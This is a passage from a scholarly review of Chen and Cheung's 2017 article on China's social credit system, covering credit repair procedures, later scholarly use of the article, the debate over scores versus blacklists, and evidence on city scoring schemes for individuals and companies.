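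Institutions can also be stricter than the national regulations. Tsinghua University's 2024 rules on consulting personnel files cite the 2018 regulations as their basis but forbid staff and students to consult their own files or those of close relatives. Members of a party branch committee, however, may consult the files of people in their branch when recruiting party members. The university approved these rules more than two years after the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. Remedies for lost files are also incomplete. Li and Wei (2025), in *A Review of China's Archival Legislation Construction During the 14th Five-Year Plan Period*, call for more detailed rules on compensating people for the distress of losing a file.

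### Credit repair

The right to correction helps people whose records are wrong. Someone who evaded a tax and later paid it has an accurate record, so they need a different remedy, which Chinese policy calls credit repair. Chen and Cheung mention rehabilitation among the interests that profiling threatened, but their proposals focus on access, correction and objections to others' use of data.

The national planning agency issued the *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* in November 2025, and they took effect on 1 April 2026. They classify negative records as minor, ordinary or serious. Minor records are generally not displayed, or are displayed for at most three months. Ordinary records are displayed for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. After the minimum period, people who have corrected their conduct and met their obligations can apply for repair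 through the Credit China website, with evidence and a public promise of good faith. The website forwards the application to the authority that made the finding, and should normally report the result within 10 working days. An authority that refuses must give reasons.

Applicants can object to a refusal, an error in a published record or how long a record is displayed. The website has one working day to pass on the objection, and the authority normally has seven working days to check it. The process is quick and free, but the right to go to court still matters because the authority is reviewing its own record or refusal.

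The new measures give the general right to repair to "credit subjects", a term that Chaoyang's 2026 regulations define to include individuals. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide to the measures by the law firm CMS, presents repair as a procedure for companies, and some provisions, such as those on businesses restructuring their debts, are written for them. But the measures also mention individuals directly, providing that Credit China should in principle not display their negative records. An individual would therefore apply for repair mainly to stop agencies from sharing the record and to have sanctions lifted. The text does not explain how the minimum display period works for a record that is never displayed. Since the period runs from the date of the official decision, it may operate as a waiting period.

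Repair changes a record's status but does not erase it. Under the credit repair measures, websites stop displaying the record, the national platform stops sharing it and updates the person's status, and the authorities lift the related sanctions, but the measures do not require anyone to delete the underlying entry. In *No Easy Way to Credit Repair*, an October 2026 commentary, the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) explains that repair changes the label from "unrepaired" to "repaired" and never deletes the historical fact. CMS calls the process "removal", although the record disappears only from the website and stays in the database behind it. A person might still demand deletion under the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires it when data are no longer necessary for their purpose.

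The courts and the central bank have separate procedures, and the result depends on which body holds the record.

| Record | How repair works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public credit record | Application through Credit China | Display and sharing stop; status changes to "repaired" |
| Court list of judgment defaulters | The court acts when the person performs or corrects the conduct | The court deletes the listing |
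| Small overdue bank loan | Automatic under a one-off scheme | The central bank's database stops displaying it |

Under its notice on one-off credit repair, the People's Bank of China agreed to hide overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan each if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The court procedure handles far more serious consequences, since being on the defaulter list can stop a person from flying. Economic Daily reports that courts added about 2.34 million entries to the list in 2025, while about 2.67 million were removed through repair. These figures count entries, so the same person may appear more than once.

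People can easily confuse the three systems. In *Can Credit China Cure Every Credit Problem?*, the credit researcher Liu Xinhai (2026) criticised a popular video for giving the impression that Credit China could deal with all three. Official repair of public credit records is free, but Liu warned that people who go to the wrong office may become targets for agents who promise to clean their records for a fee.

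## How have other scholars used and disputed the article?

Other scholars have cited the article for its findings on Chinese data protection law and its warning about privacy. The main dispute is over its emphasis on citizen ratings. Most punishments have resulted from blacklists instead, as Chen and Cheung said in their later work.

### What later works take from the article

The legal scholars Mac Síthigh and Siems compare the Chinese system with Western ratings, such as consumer credit scores and the ratings of Uber drivers, in *The Chinese Social Credit System* (Modern Law Review, 2019). They cite Chen and Cheung's findings that Chinese privacy law was fragmented and that limits on suing public authorities weakened people's rights to see and correct their records. Both findings come from the best-supported part of the 2017 article, but the Personal Information Protection Law has since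 made the first outdated and, on paper, much of the second as well.

Von Blomberg (2018) had already cited the preprint in *The Social Credit System and China's Rule of Law*, asking whether the system can fit within a legal order that limits what officials do. One possible answer, taken from the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, is a "meta" social credit system that would rate the people and bodies doing the rating. Von Blomberg then names Backer, Chen and Cheung among the observers who doubt that the system can solve its legal problems by its own methods. This is a fair use of the article, since Chen and Cheung wanted statutes and enforceable rights, but von Blomberg uses only their opinion about remedies and not their evidence.

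Other papers engage with the article less closely. The economists Devereaux and Peng (2020), in *Give us a little social credit*, list it among their references. They describe the Chinese ratings as an attempt to put trustworthiness, criminal tendencies and group loyalty on a single scale, and they compare one state rating with many ratings from competing sources. Their subject is therefore much closer to the article's account of profiling than to its study of local rules. Mo Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, cite the article once, in a list of works on privacy, fairness and surveillance. Mo Chen, of the Technical University of Munich, is not the Yongxi Chen who wrote the 2017 article with Cheung.

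### Scores or blacklists?

A handbook chapter by Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags (2023), *Social Credit System and Privacy*, describes the dispute over what the social credit system is, although it does not cite the 2017 article. Some writers see a mass surveillance apparatus that calculates a "sincerity score" for every resident from a wide range of personal data. The chapter's examples are reports in Time, Business Insider and Foreign Policy. Others see a central collection of administrative records that has little to do with surveillance or comprehensive scoring. The chapter cites two specialists in Chinese law, Jeremy Daum and Jamie Horsley, for this second view. Horsley's 2018 Foreign Policy article was titled "China's Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn't Real".

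The evidence on scoring favours Daum and Horsley. Mac Síthigh and Siems said the press was misleading in describing one data-driven rating for all citizens, because they found three separate arrangements: national blacklists, scores in pilot cities, and private scores such as Sesame Credit. They still thought each citizen might receive a single score once the system was complete. Chen and colleagues add that most citizens and companies are on no list. The courts' list of judgment defaulters, the most widely used blacklist, covered 15.78 million people between 2013 and 2020, or roughly 1 per cent of the population.

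The system can still harm privacy. Some local courts published defaulters' home addresses and photographs, and the high court of Hebei Province developed a program inside the messaging app WeChat that let users look for defaulters within 500 metres. These measures exposed people to their neighbours without scoring them. Chen and Cheung can therefore be right about privacy even if Daum and Horsley are right about scores.

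The 2017 article has something in common with both sides. Its legal analysis deals with agency records, much the same system that Daum and Horsley describe, but its claims about scores and online behaviour are based largely on press reports and on Sesame Credit.

In the HKU Bulletin of January 2018, Cheung remarked that users of big data find their purpose only after collecting the data. This fits Sesame Credit better than the blacklists, for which officials first define a breach and its penalties and then list the people who commit it. Officials do use old records for new purposes, as Chen and Cheung complained, but they have usually written those purposes down in advance.

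### Yongxi Chen's three functions

Yongxi Chen moved towards the blacklist account in *Evolution of the Social Credit System* (2019), an essay for a Cologne conference on scoring. Chen divides the system into three functions. The oldest is financial credit rating, under the central bank. The second is enforcing legal rules through joint punishment. The third is ideological, with agencies and party bodies assessing whether people live up to officially approved values, including honesty, professional dedication and patriotism.

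According to the essay, blacklisting rather than scoring triggers joint punishment in most cases. An agency matches a person to a specified breach, and other agencies then act on the match. Scoring was spreading slowly in over a dozen cities, where it led only to rewards. This corrects the 2017 article, which presented the penalties for judgment defaulters as the effects of a low rating.

The correction makes the legal objections stronger, because critics can read the memorandums that set out the penalties attached to blacklists, whereas they would have to guess at a hidden scoring formula. By May 2019 central bodies had issued 43 of these memorandums. Under Chinese law, only laws or regulations may create administrative penalties or set the conditions for licences, and a memorandum is neither. Chen argues that many of the punishments therefore lacked a proper legal basis.

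Some of the penalties were also irrelevant to the breach. A person who lied about being a blood relative of their spouse when registering a marriage could not register a business for trusted-trader status with customs. Other penalties were disproportionate. The ban on high-speed trains covered people who defied a court order to pay a debt, managers of hospitals that had broken social security service agreements, and passengers who had smoked on a train.

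Chen also found a limit to the right of correction, which the 2017 article had treated as one of the main protections. The right covers only the factual accuracy of a record, not whether the agency should have found a breach.

Mac Síthigh and Siems had written that they knew of no court challenge to the social credit system. Chen's essay cites four cases decided between November 2016 and March 2018. Courts in Wuhan and Hangzhou overturned measures because of a procedural fault or because the agency had cited no legal basis. But a court in Sanming upheld punishments that rested entirely on local policy documents, and a Beijing court held that public naming was not an administrative penalty. Chen knew of no reported case in which a court had asked whether a punishment was relevant or proportionate. At least three of the four claimants were companies, so the cases are little evidence of how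 an individual would fare.

The ideological function was the least developed in 2019, but it is the closest to the profiling that Chen and Cheung feared in 2017. The central government wanted "integrity dossiers" on students and credit records on lawyers, doctors, accountants and other professionals. Chen thought such files would make scoring easier, but that it was too early to say what part algorithms would play.

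### The "data state"

Chen and Cheung returned to the subject in *From Datafication to Data State* (2021). They define a data state as one that can use data about people to monitor, evaluate and control them so thoroughly that they have little room to defend their autonomy. They argue that China could become one if the government combined these three functions and connected them to its other surveillance projects.

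The argument relies on two terms. The "data self" is a person's identity within a system, built entirely from data about them, while the "bio-self" is the actual human being. The data self becomes dominant when officials decide how to treat someone by looking at their file. The person then has a reason to manage the file, for instance by choosing the good deeds that count most. Officials can respond by changing what counts, so any advantage the person gains doesn't last.

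Chen and Cheung use "decontextualized evaluation" to mean judging different kinds of conduct on one scale of trustworthiness. A person may be careless with money but honest at work, and a bank would care about the first trait and an employer about the second. The label "untrustworthy" doesn't distinguish between them. It also leaves out the reasons for the conduct, since someone who fails to pay a court judgment may be too poor to pay or may be hiding assets. An airline doesn't need to look up the court case behind the label before refusing to sell a ticket.

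Joint punishment makes this worse because it is partly automatic. Once one agency blacklists a person, the others adopt its finding without investigating the facts, and decide only whether the listing leads to a penalty under the social credit rules. *From Datafication to Data State* counts 51 national memorandums by October 2020, of which 45 helped administrative agencies enforce the law. These agencies often decide unilaterally, without the contest between two parties that a court provides, so a mistake by the first agency can spread to all the others.

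The article also reports that by the end of 2020, legislatures in nine provincial-level regions had passed social credit regulations, and another seven had drafts pending. At least 21 cities had scoring programmes by May 2019. Most offered modest benefits for a high score, such as faster paperwork or cheaper public services, and rarely set out punishments for a low one. Chen and Cheung suggest this may be because officials remembered the public anger over the penalties in Suining County.

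Chen and Cheung's largest revision concerns big data, which was in the title of their 2017 article. In 2021 they wrote that only the financial credit rating function used big data analytics, and only to a limited extent. The rest of the system mostly shared records and matched names against lists, so the "profiling" in the 2017 title was largely a prediction.

Chen and Cheung kept their main conclusion, that individuals have no effective control, and now add that a person who gets a record corrected still cannot challenge the system that uses it. They also kept their concern about data moving between unrelated parts of life, with new examples. In some cities, the system forwarded credit records to the officials who watch over each small block of a neighbourhood. One city in Shandong let people who scored well on an ideological training app exchange their points for cheaper bank loans. The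 app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020. Chen and Cheung take this as a probable sign that people wanted to improve their credit profiles, but the number of users alone does not show why they signed up.

The data self is harder to accept as an account of ordinary life in China. *From Datafication to Data State* says that the system was developing a unique data self for each citizen, but as Chen and colleagues point out, most citizens are on neither a blacklist nor a "redlist", the official list of praiseworthy people. The state does hold data on everyone, but that is different from evaluating them. The file already matters more than the person's circumstances for a defaulter who cannot board a train, while the danger to someone on neither list depends on whether the government carries out the integration that Chen and Cheung fear.

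### City scores and company ratings

The most detailed recent evidence on scoring comes from Chen and Grossklags, who collected public documents and looked at local platforms between February and May 2024. They identified 56 scoring systems for individuals, 55 run by cities and one by Hainan Province. China has almost 700 cities at prefecture and county level, so fewer than one in ten had a scheme. Chen and Cheung reported only 21 cities for 2019, but the two counts come from different researchers and may not be strictly comparable. None of the 56 schemes began after 2022, which suggests the spread had slowed. Some, including those in Hohhot and Anqing, still had no clear scoring method.

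The schemes mostly reward people. A high score may bring parking discounts, library loans without a deposit, or medical treatment before payment, while the rules often mention no penalty for a low score. This focus on rewards agrees with Yongxi Chen's 2019 findings and with the central guideline of March 2025, which treats local ratings of individuals as a reference for rewards. Chen and Grossklags classify the schemes as mandatory for adults who live and work in the city, yet they measure the size of Hangzhou's scheme by its five million registered users. If residents have to register before they can use a score, many may never notice that they have one.

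Chen and Cheung complained in 2017 that people did not know what counted towards a rating. This is still true in some places but not in others. Hangzhou does not disclose its formula, and Hainan reveals very little. Changde, in Hunan Province, publishes its points. Residents there gain 20 points for donating to charity and lose 30 for smoking where it is banned. In Yiwu, residents gain three points for donating more than 10,000 yuan and lose one for ignoring a traffic signal. Publishing the points lets residents check their scores, but it also lets richer residents regain lost points by donating. Chen and Cheung raised a similar objection in 2021 to rules that let people repair their credit through charity.

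Scores have much more serious consequences for companies. In the places that Chen and Grossklags studied, the local scheme covers every company registered there, and compliance with the law always carries the most weight, at more than 40 per cent. A good rating can mean fewer inspections and easier access to government contracts, and a bad one can mean the reverse. In Changde, the lowest-rated companies cannot apply for projects that use government funds. Zhejiang Province sorted about 2.65 million companies by risk, placed 186,000 of them in the highest-risk category, and used the results in more than 220,000 inspections.

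The central government also seems more interested in rating companies than in rating citizens. It scores cities out of 100 on how well they build the social credit system. Under the 2022 criteria, 53 of those points depend on how cities apply the system, mainly to businesses, and no indicator gives separate weight to setting up a personal scoring scheme. A city can lose points for misusing credit measures or extending them too widely. Nevertheless, ten cities signed an agreement in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's personal scores, so that a resident with a high score in one city could claim benefits in the others.
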